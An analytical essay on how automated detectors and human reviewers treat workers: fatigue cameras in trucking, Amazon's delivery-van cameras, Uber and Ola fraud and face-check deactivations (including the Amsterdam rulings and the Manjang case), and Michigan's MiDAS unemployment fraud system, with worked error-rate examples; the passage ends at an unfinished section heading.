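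Vendors can hide a weak fatigue detector behind a good overall figure. Higginson, Dawson and Sprajcer (2019) interviewed staff at 12 transport companies for *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, and the companies reported about four distraction events for each fatigue event. Suppose 95 percent of distraction alerts are correct but only 21 percent of fatigue alerts are. At that ratio, 80 percent of all alerts would be correct, and a manager who relied on that number would be far too confident that a driver flagged for falling asleep had done so.

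The South African company responded fairly gently to repeated fatigue events, often by changing the driver's roster or giving paid leave. Leave may not have helped, though. Drivers who had been off for more than 48 hours had about four times the odds of a fatigue event as those off for 9 to 12 hours, and one driver crashed on the first day back after 20 days away. An operations executive explained that some drivers travel home to another province, return by taxi on their last day off, and get two or three hours' sleep before driving a truck.

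### What happened when the company was told

Seeing Machines' *Managing fatigue in commercial transport operations litepaper* presents a 2017 field study by Fitzharris and colleagues as evidence for involving people outside the cab. The study used data from 342 trucks at one Australian freight company, covering 79.8 million km from 2011 onwards. At first the cameras recorded events without alerting anyone. Later they warned the driver with a sound and a vibrating seat. In the last period, the monitoring centre also notified the company's dispatchers, who could talk to the driver, recommend a break or send a replacement. In all three periods, analysts verified each event using a three-second video and the truck's speed, acceleration and location.

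| | No feedback | Warning in the cab | Warning and contact from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified fatigue events per 1,000 hours driven | 56 | 17.9 | 1.3 |
| Trips with at least one event | 3.74% | 1.3% | 0.18% |
| Reduction after statistical adjustment | – | 66% | 94% |

The cameras spread through the fleet gradually, so the later periods included many more trucks. But the 16 trucks present throughout had similar results, with reductions of 69 and 97 percent.

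These effects are large. The warning to the driver alone accounts for most of the fall, and the company's involvement removed about five-sixths of what was left. Analysts could have become stricter once a confirmed event meant a phone call to a driver's employer, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole second drop. They would have had to reject five of every six events they had previously accepted, and the company could check their footage.

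It is harder to say what else changed. The study did not randomly assign trucks to the three conditions, and the company already had an unusually strong safety programme and added information on fatigue and health to it in 2011. Seeing Machines funded the study, and one of the four researchers had become its chief scientific officer for human factors. The study also counted eye closures rather than crashes.

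The study provides almost no information about the camera's accuracy. It reports the events that analysts confirmed, but not how many flags they rejected or how many drowsy drivers the camera missed. A detector with a positive predictive value of 20 percent could have produced the same table as one with a value of 90 percent.

The study also doesn't show what happened to the drivers. The researchers did not know who was driving or what the company did after a call. Dispatchers may have sent tired drivers to rest and planned better rosters, but the company may also have moved the drivers with the most events to other work or dismissed them. Either would have lowered the event rate. Citing the 94 percent as proof that monitoring is good for drivers assumes the first explanation.

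### Scores, bonuses and appeals at Amazon

In 2021 Amazon began fitting its US delivery vans with cameras from Netradyne, whose software monitors both the driver and the road. The drivers work for small delivery companies under contract to Amazon. Vice interviewed drivers in several states and the owner of one such company, and obtained documents that explain the scoring.

Each event counted toward a weekly rating, from "fantastic" to "poor", for both the driver and the delivery company. A company needed fewer than five events per 100 routes to be rated "fantastic" on distraction. One owner said that the top rating was worth an extra 15 cents a package and that a company could not survive without the bonus.

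A driver can use up that allowance without doing anything wrong. Suppose a driver checks the mirrors 500 times on a route, or 50,000 times in 100 routes. Even with a specificity of 99.99 percent per check, the camera would mistake one check in 10,000 for distraction, so the company would get five false events and miss the target.

The cameras' mistakes about context also counted against drivers. A driver in Los Angeles said the camera flagged him for following too closely whenever another car cut in front of him. Other drivers described flags for stopping beyond a stop sign to see past a bush, and for a stop-sign violation on a dirt road that had no stop sign.

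The delivery company lost money for an event even if the camera was wrong, and it could pass the loss on to its drivers. One owner messaged drivers that if they were flagged for any event, "your incentive will be gone automatically". Drivers on that team would lose the incentive even over a false alarm, unless someone overturned the event first.

Amazon told Vice that its employees manually review every event that a delivery company appeals, so that errors do not affect drivers or companies. Four drivers and the owner of a delivery company said that appealing wasn't possible in most circumstances. The owner considered it futile because there were so many events, each took time to check, and Amazon seldom overturned one. A driver in Oklahoma said managers would not bother to appeal without clear evidence, and one in Texas said Amazon did not answer requests to see the images. Both accounts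 could be true, because reviewing every appeal protects few people if drivers have to persuade their employer to file one and can't see the evidence. These drivers did have an employer who might argue for them, unlike a ride-hailing driver whose account a platform closes.

Amazon has defended the cameras on safety grounds, telling Vice that accidents had fallen by 48 percent and sign and signal violations by 77 percent since it installed them. In 2023 it told Royle that the collision rate was down 35 percent and that it was incorrect to claim the cameras had any purpose other than safety. An article in the AI Incident Database objects that nobody outside Amazon knows how it collected the earlier figures, and that drivers may have learned to avoid false flags. Some drivers told Vice they stopped twice at each junction, once for the camera and once where they could see. Others put stickers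 over the lens. The collision figures are better evidence than the violation figures, since a driver can't avoid a collision just by doing what the software counts as safe, but without a comparison group they don't show how much the cameras contributed.

Netradyne concedes the general problem in *The Hidden Cost of False Positives*: "False in-cab alerts teach a fast lesson: ignore the next one." Its examples are alerts triggered when another vehicle cuts the driver off or when the camera sees a stop sign for another lane. The company says its own system understands the whole scene well enough to avoid such errors, and in *Fleet safety built for Amazon Delivery Operations* it advertises alerts that are about 99 percent accurate. Whether that would satisfy a driver depends on what counts as accurate. If the software correctly reports that a driver's head was turned, the alert might count as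 accurate even though the driver was looking in a mirror.

The Vice interviews are five years old and come from people with complaints, so they can't establish an error rate for today's cameras. The cameras are still in use, and *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026), an opinion piece published in November, describes them as watching drivers continually. Royle cites a report in The Information that too many violations could get a driver fired. There appear to be no published figures on how many drivers have lost their jobs over camera events or how many appeals succeed.

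### What a clip can settle

Compared with someone investigating a drug log, a reviewer with video has a large advantage. A clip can show a phone in the driver's hand, or fingers in a beard. If a second camera faces the road, it can show the car that cut in or the missing stop sign. These checks take only seconds. The drivers whom Higginson and colleagues interviewed unanimously supported road-facing cameras, because they felt that people had previously assumed the truck driver was at fault. (The regulator had chosen the companies from volunteers, so opponents of cameras were probably scarce.)

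The clip proves less about fatigue. It can show that a driver's eyes were shut for two seconds at 90 km/h, which is dangerous whatever the reason, but a reviewer can only infer that the driver was sleepy, and must infer still more to conclude that the driver came to work unfit. Under the EU's technical rules, a manufacturer that wants to use video to establish how drowsy its test drivers were needs at least three sleep experts, who must finish their ratings without consulting one another. A Guardian analyst's three seconds of footage are enough to justify ringing a driver and suggesting a break, but they would be poor grounds for dismissal.

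An employer could reduce the problem by having analysts record only what they saw, such as "eyes closed for two seconds", and leaving someone with more evidence to judge whether the driver was fatigued. *Fatigue and Distraction Detection Technology* (2024), from Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator, similarly advises companies to consider an alert together with the driver's recent work and sleep. The regulator also points out that drivers can usually control what distracts them but not a microsleep, which makes punishing them for a microsleep hard to justify as a deterrent.

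Only the driver knows how much they slept, and a driver who expects to lose a shift or a bonus has a reason to lie about it. An employer that uses fatigue flags for discipline therefore loses some of the evidence it needs to interpret them. A model policy in the NHVR guidelines would keep the data out of performance evaluations except where events are repeated. That exception is reasonable for a driver who keeps picking up a phone, but riskier for fatigue, because glasses that cause one false flag will probably cause more.

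Guardian's camera starts recording only when it detects an event. This protects privacy, and most of the drivers Higginson and colleagues interviewed preferred it to continuous surveillance. But missed episodes leave no footage, so nobody can estimate the detector's sensitivity from the clips.

Some vendors now put a second program between the camera and the manager. Automotive Fleet describes one from LightMetrics that filters out probable false alarms in the cloud. This may spare drivers many unnecessary conversations with managers, but a filter that uses the same footage is likely to repeat some of the camera's mistakes. The patent *Driver alerting and feedback* describes a system that would let drivers mark an alert as false almost as soon as it sounds, because they may not remember which alerts were wrong by the end of a shift or a week. A reviewer could then check the driver's objection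 against the road-facing video before the event affected the driver's score.

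## Ride-hailing and delivery accounts closed after a fraud flag or a failed face check

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms can end a person's income by closing an account, which they call deactivation. An Uber driver, unlike the driver of an Amazon van, has no manager who might object to a flag, and usually deals with the company through an app and by email. Platforms close accounts for many reasons, including low ratings and late deliveries, but two kinds of detector flag workers for suspected dishonesty. One scores trips for signs of fraud, and the other compares a worker's selfie with the photograph on file to check who is using the account.

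### What the detectors measure

Uber's fraud software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules, according to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's summary of a Dutch court case. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber's systems looked for behavior such as taking unnecessary detours that raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Ola, a rival company, used a "fraud probability score", according to the summary of another case in WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

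Whether a detour is fraud depends on why the driver took it, and a GPS track doesn't record the reason. A driver also covers extra distance when avoiding a closed road or following the passenger's directions. A driver may accept a trip in good faith and then abandon it because the passenger never appears or a tyre goes flat. Someone who often works near roadworks or a crowded stadium will do these things repeatedly. The platform can check some of these explanations, since there is usually a passenger it can ask about a detour.

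In a face check, the app asks the worker to take a selfie. The software converts the selfie and the profile photograph to sets of numbers, measures how similar they are, and passes the worker if the similarity is above a threshold. A genuine user can fail because of a dark room, an old profile photograph or a new beard. Platforms can also look for log-ins so close in time but so far apart that one person is unlikely to have made both. A faulty location signal could produce the same pattern.

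Unlike most other flags, a failed face check is easy to repeat. A second photograph also provides new evidence, which a second look at the first one does not. Suppose, with invented rates, that 1 selfie in 200 comes from somebody other than the account holder, and that the software rejects 95 percent of those and 1 percent of genuine ones. Of 100,000 selfies, it will reject 475 from impostors and 995 from genuine users, so only 32 percent of the rejections are correct. The app then asks everyone it rejected for another selfie in better light. If the impostors fail at the same rate as before and one in ten of the genuine users fails again, the software will reject 451 impostors and about 100 genuine users, so 82 percent of the second rejections are correct.

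### Uber's two reviewers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases about such decisions. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, brought the cases to support a driver in Portugal and members of a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Four drivers challenged Uber's closure of their accounts, six others wanted data from Uber, and a third group wanted data from Ola, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*.

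Uber had accused the four drivers of fraud and told them that its decision was final. It told one driver what behaviour had led to the account's closure, but told the other three only that they had committed fraud. The drivers argued that software alone had made the decision, which EU data-protection law generally forbids when the consequences for a person are serious.

Uber replied that the software was only the first step and that two members of its operational risk team had made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances besides the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud. As described, this is a proper review, and a lower court had accepted it.

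The appeal court concluded that the reviews by Uber's employees were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers' lawyer. According to BDK Advokati, Uber failed to explain how the employees had influenced the decisions about the three drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side.

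The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, which nobody disputed, and the court accepted that a human had probably played a real part. He was also the driver Uber had told what he was alleged to have done.

An interview is good evidence that someone did more than press a button, and it lets the driver mention the closed road, but it doesn't establish that the reviewer got the answer right. The three successful drivers won because of how Uber had decided, which doesn't show that they were innocent. Two employees could study trip records carefully without ever speaking to a driver, but Uber would have needed to show that they had done so. A protocol shows only what the staff were supposed to do. Case notes that cited evidence from outside the software would have helped, as would a count of the flags that the team had rejected.

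### What the court ordered

Uber also had to tell the three drivers how the software had reached its result. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the explanation had to include the factors behind the decision and their relative weights at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the drivers to understand why they had lost their work.

Uber had argued that this information was a trade secret, and that disclosing it would benefit competitors and help cheats evade its checks. The court answered that the legal exception Uber relied on covers copies of personal data, not information about automated decisions, and that Uber hadn't argued that a complete refusal was proportionate.

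The worry about cheats is reasonable, because a driver who knows how long a detour triggers a flag can stay just below that length. But a driver can answer an accusation without knowing the threshold. A platform could list the dates of the disputed trips and the routes it considers too long without revealing how its software ranks them. Drivers could then explain those trips without learning much that would help them cheat undetected.

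In the Ola case, the court treated the calculation of fraud probability scores as an automated decision, so drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind the scores. An Amsterdam court had already ruled against Ola on some decisions in March 2021. Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, told UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that he knew of no earlier court ruling that workers were subject to automated decisions as EU law defines them. Metikoš (2023) notes in a Dutch commentary, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), that the appeal court granted most of the drivers' requests for information in 2023, and expects large consequences for the right to an explanation.

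In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order to provide an explanation to two of the drivers, one in Britain and one in Portugal. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a penalty of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. This appears to be the latest published stage of the lawsuit.

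### The period before anyone looked

A separate investigation examined the temporary suspensions that come before a decision to close an account permanently. It began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers, and in August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million. Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. The Dutch authority also found that software had permanently closed some accounts because of low customer ratings.

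Uber disputes the finding about permanent closures and is appealing against the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently close such accounts without human review. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the conduct dates from 2018 to 2022 and that the authority says Uber has since stopped it. According to Newman's *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* (2026), the appeals could take several years.

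If both the regulator and the appeal court are right, the software stopped a driver's pay at once, and employees later confirmed the closure without adding much. Even a thorough review by those employees would have come after the driver had begun losing income. How much this matters depends on how long "brief" was, and Uber gave no average length in its statement to Reuters.

PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a claim for compensation. WIE International, a foundation, has brought a collective claim in the Netherlands whose first ground is that Uber automatically sets drivers' pay and allocates trips, according to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*.

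### Pa Edrissa Manjang

Human reviewers apparently made the mistake in the case of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier of African descent who delivers for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire. He started in November 2019. On the evening of April 30, 2021, Uber Eats emailed him that it had permanently removed him for repeatedly sharing his account. Later that night, he received another message saying that he had failed a face check. He replied that he had not shared his account, that the algorithm appeared to be racist, and that this was probably why he was asked for photographs several times a day.

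The preliminary judgment in *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (Employment Tribunals, 2022) sets out the process that Uber later described in its defence. Couriers could choose a check by computer or by people. In a human check, three specialists compared the selfie with the profile photograph, and the courier failed if at least two of them saw no match or thought the selfie was a photograph of a photograph. Three people also reviewed any selfie that the computer rejected. Couriers could let a substitute use their account if they registered that person, so after a first failure Uber asked whether they had done so. A second failure at any later time closed the account, subject to appeal.

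According to Uber, Manjang completed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. He passed all 36 that he chose to have done by computer and six of the seven that he chose to have done by human reviewers. The one he failed used a selfie from December 1, 2020. Uber looked at the picture again during the dispute and concluded that it was dark but probably did show him.

This doesn't prove that the people were less accurate than the software, because if the one failure had been equally likely to occur in any of the 43 checks, there was a 16 percent chance that it would be in one of the seven done by people. Manjang's lawyers also argued that the records left out some of his photographs. An Uber witness said that the missing attempts were times when the check had not worked, which did not count as failures.

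Requiring two of three specialists to agree before rejecting a selfie may be a strong safeguard when the photograph is clear. If each specialist wrongly rejects 5 percent of genuine selfies and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will wrongly reject about 0.7 percent. The safeguard is weaker when the photograph is dark, because all three specialists see the same picture. If it is so dark that each has a 50 percent chance of rejecting it, the majority also has a 50 percent chance. Asking for another selfie would then help more than adding a fourth specialist.

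A first failure counts no matter how long ago it happened, which also puts honest couriers at risk. A courier checked as often as Manjang was would take about 68 checks a year. If 1 percent of those checks end in a wrongful failure even after human review, and the failures are unrelated, about 15 percent of honest couriers will have at least two within a year.

Uber says Manjang never had a second failed photograph. It says it closed his account because of four attempted log-ins on April 28 and 29, whose times and locations suggested more than one person might be using the account. Its messages to him had given different reasons.

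| | Messages to Manjang in 2021 | Uber's later defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the closure | Account sharing, a failed face check and "continued mismatches" | Unusual log-ins, after one failed photograph five months earlier |
| Who had rejected his photograph | Not explained | Human specialists |
| What happened to his complaint | An agent assured him that Uber had reviewed his account | It never reached the independent review team |

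Manjang asked for a human to look at his photographs. Uber admits that staff sent his complaint to the wrong support team, which had no access to the face-check records needed to correct the mistake. An agent on that team, named Ken, told him that Uber would never discriminate and that the decision stood.

Uber restored the account on September 16, 2021, after 139 days. It could not confirm the December failure because the selfie was no longer available for privacy reasons, though it was later recovered. Nobody told Manjang he could work again, which Uber attributes to staff absences and confusion about which team should tell him. Uber says it noticed the reactivation only when the press reported that he planned to sue.

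Manjang brought claims for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. The ADCU and Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, funded the case. Uber asked the tribunal to dismiss it before trial, arguing that he had blamed an algorithm for a human error. His lawyers responded that people can also be worse at recognising faces of another race, and asked to add the human checks to the claim.

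In July 2022 Judge Frazer allowed the addition and refused to dismiss the case. The judge noted that both sides accepted Manjang had not received the correct reasons at the time. The tribunal had no documents about the suspicious log-ins and no written copy of Uber's procedures, so it could not decide without fuller disclosure.

The tribunal never heard the full evidence. The parties settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum, two and a half years after the claim began. Manjang's solicitors, Bates Wells, pointed out that the case was still at a preliminary stage. A final hearing had been due that November, according to BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024). So no tribunal decided whether the software or the reviewers were biased, or whether the process worked as Uber described. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that Manjang still works for Uber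 Eats. Uber said after the settlement that its identity check includes "robust human review".

### How many closures are mistakes?

No platform or regulator appears to have published a rate of wrongful closures. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) has the most detailed recent figures, including a survey of 127 platform workers in Texas. Forty had lost access to an account at least once, and nearly half of those said the company eventually found they had done nothing wrong.

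The survey was small and not random. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association, hired a platform worker in each of three cities to find respondents through social media, flyers and personal contact. Respondents completed the survey online between December 2022 and March 2023 and received a $15 gift card. Of 476 people who answered at least one question, Human Rights Watch kept 127 after removing ineligible and suspect responses and outliers. People who had lost an account may have been more willing to respond, and nobody checked the answers against company records. The 40 also include people who lost accounts because of late deliveries or ratings, so the result is not an error rate for fraud software or face checks.

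About 19 reported mistakes among 40 people are hard to explain as rare bad luck, and the true number could be higher, because more than a third of the 40 could not work out how to appeal. If none of them was cleared, about 19 of the remaining 26 were, or roughly seven in ten. Innocent people probably try harder to appeal, so this rate is weak evidence about those who gave up.

Other figures are even harder to compare. WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* cites a 2023 survey of 900 current app-based drivers in which 40 percent said that a ride-hailing company had deactivated them in the previous year. Human Rights Watch found that 31 percent of its respondents had been deactivated at some point during their time on the apps. Uber told Reuters that it had closed 126 accounts in Europe because of low ratings in 2021, and cited this as evidence that the fine was disproportionate.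 That count excludes drivers whom Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority has not published a count of the drivers affected.

Uber claims to resolve 99 percent of appeals within three days. WageIndicator contrasts this with the case of Steve McDougall, an Uber Eats courier whose appeal took several months. He worked overtime for another app to earn 70 percent of his previous income, and relied on lower credit card payments and a pause in child support.

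Both versions can be true, since McDougall may belong to the other 1 percent. The larger problem is that a company can resolve an appeal by rejecting it. Uber Eats answered Manjang's complaints and confirmed its decision within 14 hours of removing him. If it had counted that exchange as an appeal, his case would have been included in the 99 percent, even though he didn't get his account back until more than four months later.

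### Appeals after the pay has stopped

Favor, a Texas delivery company, closed a courier's account because she had supposedly failed to complete a delivery. The courier, whom Human Rights Watch calls Lucy M., sent photographs and location data showing that she had completed it, and Favor restored her account after a week. By then she was behind on her rent. A delivery app normally has the location data already, so someone at Favor could probably have checked it before closing the account.

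Losses of this size matter to people with little saved, and 44 of the 127 respondents in the Texas survey said they could not cover a $400 emergency expense. Human Rights Watch recommends that platforms compensate workers for lost wages when a closure is found to be wrong or poorly supported. Back pay would be fair, but it arrives after the rent is due. Platforms could instead pay average earnings during the review, as a hospital could for a suspended nurse. This would also give them a reason to finish quickly, though they would end up paying some people who had cheated.

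Workers also need to know which event to explain, because otherwise their appeal can't add new evidence about it. A third of the deactivated respondents in Texas had received no explanation, and most found the explanation unclear. Three of the four Uber drivers in Amsterdam knew only that the company suspected fraud. Manjang spent months disputing a failed face check that, by Uber's later account, had not triggered the closure, and he could hardly have explained log-ins he had not heard about.

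The number of successful appeals is a poor guide to the number of mistakes. The table shows two invented platforms that each close 1,000 accounts and reinstate only innocent workers.

| | Accurate detector, easy appeals | Poor detector, difficult appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent workers among the 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Share of them who appeal and win | 90% | 18% |
| Closures reversed | 90 | 90 |
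| Innocent workers still shut out | 10 | 410 |

Both platforms could report reversing 9 percent of closures. Someone would have to reopen a random sample of the closures that nobody appealed to tell the platforms apart.

Some workers don't appeal even when they have proof. Shipt, a grocery delivery company, told a courier in Austin whom Human Rights Watch calls Sandra C. that more than 10 percent of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her records showed one late delivery in more than 60 that month. She took the course because it seemed easier than appealing, so the mistaken flag never entered the appeal figures. Shipt then closed her account, claiming she hadn't completed the course, and made her take it twice more before letting her back.

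Others may not know they can ask for a person to review the decision. According to PPC Land, a survey by the Dutch authority found that nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands did not know about their right to human intervention in automated decisions.

### When a platform has to act quickly

The platforms' best argument for acting before a review is passenger safety. If a stranger is using a driver's account, passengers are riding with someone the platform has not vetted. Uber introduced its face check as a safety feature and to satisfy its licensing requirements in Britain, according to Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*. If the account stayed open during a three-day review, an impostor could keep driving, and the check would not protect passengers in the meantime.

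The risk that an impostor is driving justifies a short block on very weak evidence. If blocking an innocent driver until they take another selfie does a harm of 1, and stopping an impostor has a benefit of 100, a block is worthwhile when the chance that the driver is an impostor exceeds about 1 percent. That risk does not justify a long closure, which adds little protection once the driver is blocked, just as dismissing a suspected spy adds little once they have lost access to secrets. If the closure has an added benefit of 100 and months without work do a harm of 1,000, the threshold rises to 91 percent.

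The danger is usually smaller in food delivery than in ride-hailing, though customers still open the door to a stranger and the platform still needs to know who is working. In Manjang's case, Uber suspected that several people were using one account. It could have asked for a selfie at each unusual log-in, which would have tested that suspicion directly and let him keep working whenever the selfie showed him.

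The case for acting quickly is even weaker for inflated fares, because a delay of a few days mostly costs money that the platform can recover. The platform could withhold the difference between the fare charged and the fare for the shorter route, and leave the driver's account open while someone asks the passengers why the trip took so long.

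## Michigan's unemployment fraud system, with and without human review

Ride-hailing platforms don't publish how many of their fraud decisions are wrong. Michigan has done so for software that accused people of unemployment fraud, with separate error counts for decisions made by software alone and decisions in which an employee played some part. The people accused had already lost their jobs. The state could end their benefits, then take their tax refunds and part of the wages from their next job.

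Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. When it later re-examined the decisions, it reversed 85 percent of those made by software alone and 44 percent of those with some human involvement. The two groups of cases differed in other ways that could explain most of this gap, so the figures do not establish that human review halved the error rate.

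### How ordinary pay records became evidence of fraud

According to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the agency spent about $44 million on MiDAS and hoped to cut more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. A contractor recommended automation for another reason, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. Staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive, and the contractor wanted to "reverse the Agency culture". That reluctance may have protected some innocent claimants.

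MiDAS compared the earnings claimants reported every two weeks with those employers reported every quarter. If an employer had not broken down a worker's pay by week, the software divided the quarter's total equally among its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other eight. Her employer reports $6,500. MiDAS counts this as $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each of the eight weeks. Both reports are true, and the formula alone creates the mismatch. Anyone who lost a job partway through a quarter and claimed benefits at once could produce the same pattern.

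Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. Another claimant, whom Northern Express calls Martin, had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment to report a weekly figure, but her employer reported her actual pay for each week, and the software treated the difference as fraud.

Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional misrepresentation, and MiDAS could not judge intent. It sent each flagged person a questionnaire that asked whether they had deliberately given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The software's rules treated anyone who chose "I needed the money" for the second question as guilty of fraud, even if they had answered no to the first. The same applied to people who said someone else had filed or certified the claim for them.

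The system also treated people as guilty by default if they did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Many had little chance of replying. The software reviewed claims up to six years old, so some questionnaires went to people who had stopped receiving benefits long ago. Online users got a generic email that didn't mention fraud, and the agency kept writing to the same addresses even after the post office had returned its letters.

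For an overpayment of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the amount, on top of repayment and interest of 1 percent a month. Patti Jo Cahoo's bill was $7,095 for benefits and $28,380 in penalties. People had 30 days to appeal, after which MiDAS automatically demanded the money and began intercepting tax refunds. A timely appeal did not always stop this. According to the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman protested a $19,910 bill in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later, the agency declared its findings against him "null and void" and returned his money.

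### From decisions to people

The main figures come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The total number of reversals comes from SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

| | Software alone | Some human involvement | Total |
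|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 | 62,784 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% | 70% |
| Decisions reversed | about 34,000 | about 10,000 | 43,928 |
| People affected, roughly | 27,000 | 8,000 | 35,000 |

The last row is an estimate. The state said the cases involved 49,910 people, or about 1.26 decisions each, and the estimate assumes the same average for the reversed decisions. If the 49,910 also includes people whose only case had gone to appeal, the estimate falls to about 32,000.

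Sources sometimes report counts of decisions as counts of people. WCMU's *State unemployment fraud review vindicates over 44-thousand* (2017) reported that the agency had falsely accused 44,000 people, but that is the number of reversed decisions. Charette's "34,000-plus individuals" is 85 percent of the 40,195 software decisions. The federal court's count of 67,740 individuals is probably also a count of decisions, because the 62,784 unappealed cases and the 4,955 resolved on appeal add up to 67,739.

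An earlier figure, that MiDAS was wrong 93 percent of the time, comes from a smaller review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had examined only some of 53,633 flagged cases. The Associated Press (2017) specified that the 93 percent applied to decisions made by the computer system. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reviewed more than 20,000 such decisions in 2016. If the agency reversed 93 percent of 20,000 decisions, it would have had to reverse about 77 percent of the rest for the average across all 40,195 to be 85 percent.

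The later decisions may have had a lower rate because the agency changed how it sorted them. It counted roughly 28,000 decisions with some staff involvement in May 2017, but only 22,589 in August. If it moved several thousand of these decisions into the software group, they would have lowered that group's average.

### What the employees did

An employee could have carried out any stage of a MiDAS case except generating the questionnaire. Some employees opened a case after an employer objected, or clicked on a screen to record that no reply had arrived. Others decided whether there was fraud, but they used the same if-then rules as the software. The plaintiffs first alleged that humans had hardly ever been involved, but later dropped that claim and argued that the oversight was cursory.

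In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed his handwritten answers from 2012 into MiDAS and opened the file. About four hours later, the software closed it as fraud. One employee testified that she saw no evidence of automated decision-making in his case, and another swore that she had decided it herself.

Michelle Davison's case had more human involvement. Her former employer said she had quit, and the agency sent the questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived. She later gave the agency the address of a homeless shelter, but it never sent the questionnaire again. An examiner swore that he had decided her case on the information he would have had at the time, and that his manager had approved the decision. Two people had apparently looked at the case, but neither had her side of the story. She won a late appeal in 2017.

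The state has used very different definitions of an automated decision. In its published review, it attributed 64 percent of the unappealed decisions to the computer. In connection with a lawsuit, the agency estimated that about 14.8 percent of all its fraud decisions in the period were potentially "auto-adjudicated" as the plaintiffs used the term. An error rate for decisions with "some human involvement" therefore depends heavily on which definition the agency used to sort the cases.

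### Why the software's decisions fared worse

The agency did not randomly assign cases to the software or to staff. A federal monitoring report quoted by the district court found that most of the intentional-misrepresentation cases examined were automated decisions against people who had not returned the questionnaire. When the agency re-examined its decisions, it reversed every fraud finding based on a failure to reply. These reversals show that the agency lacked evidence of fraud, but they do not show that an employee would have judged the cases correctly.

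This rule alone could account for the whole gap. If 73 percent of the software's decisions were defaults, and the agency reversed all of those and 44 percent of the rest, the software's overall reversal rate would be 85 percent. If none of the decisions involving employees were defaults, the published figures could look the same even if the employees had no effect on accuracy. The actual share of defaults is unknown, and some decisions with human involvement, such as Davison's, were also defaults, so this example shows only that the gap doesn't have to come from better human judgement.

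The employees may still have helped. But if the flags they reviewed were wrong as often as the software's, and they kept every correct one, they would have had to dismiss about 62,000 flags to reach a reversal rate of 44 percent. In its review, the state counted only cases that ended in a finding of fraud, and no count of dismissed flags appears to have been published.

The employees' mistakes are better documented. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 decisions with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5 percent. It gave these reasons:

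| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| The agency contacted the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There was no overpayment | 5% |
| A hearing office had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Nearly three-quarters of the reversals involved the averaging formula. An employee who saw only a quarterly total and the claimant's reports would see the same false mismatch as the software, however carefully they looked. Without the decisions reversed for this reason, the reversal rate would have been about 20 percent. Abandoning the formula would therefore have prevented more of these errors than asking employees to reread the same records. Contacting claimants, which produced 15 percent of the reversals, is a more useful task for a reviewer.

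A reversal does not prove that someone was innocent. The agency reversed decisions based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often didn't, so some claimants whose decisions were reversed may have cheated. The Talent Investment Agency also said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In those cases, the software had correctly detected an overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud.

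An upheld decision does not prove guilt either. The agency had billed Kristen Mendyk for more than $32,000. In a settlement during her bankruptcy, she admitted fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70, terms that an innocent person might well have accepted.

### Ten thousand reversals with a human involved

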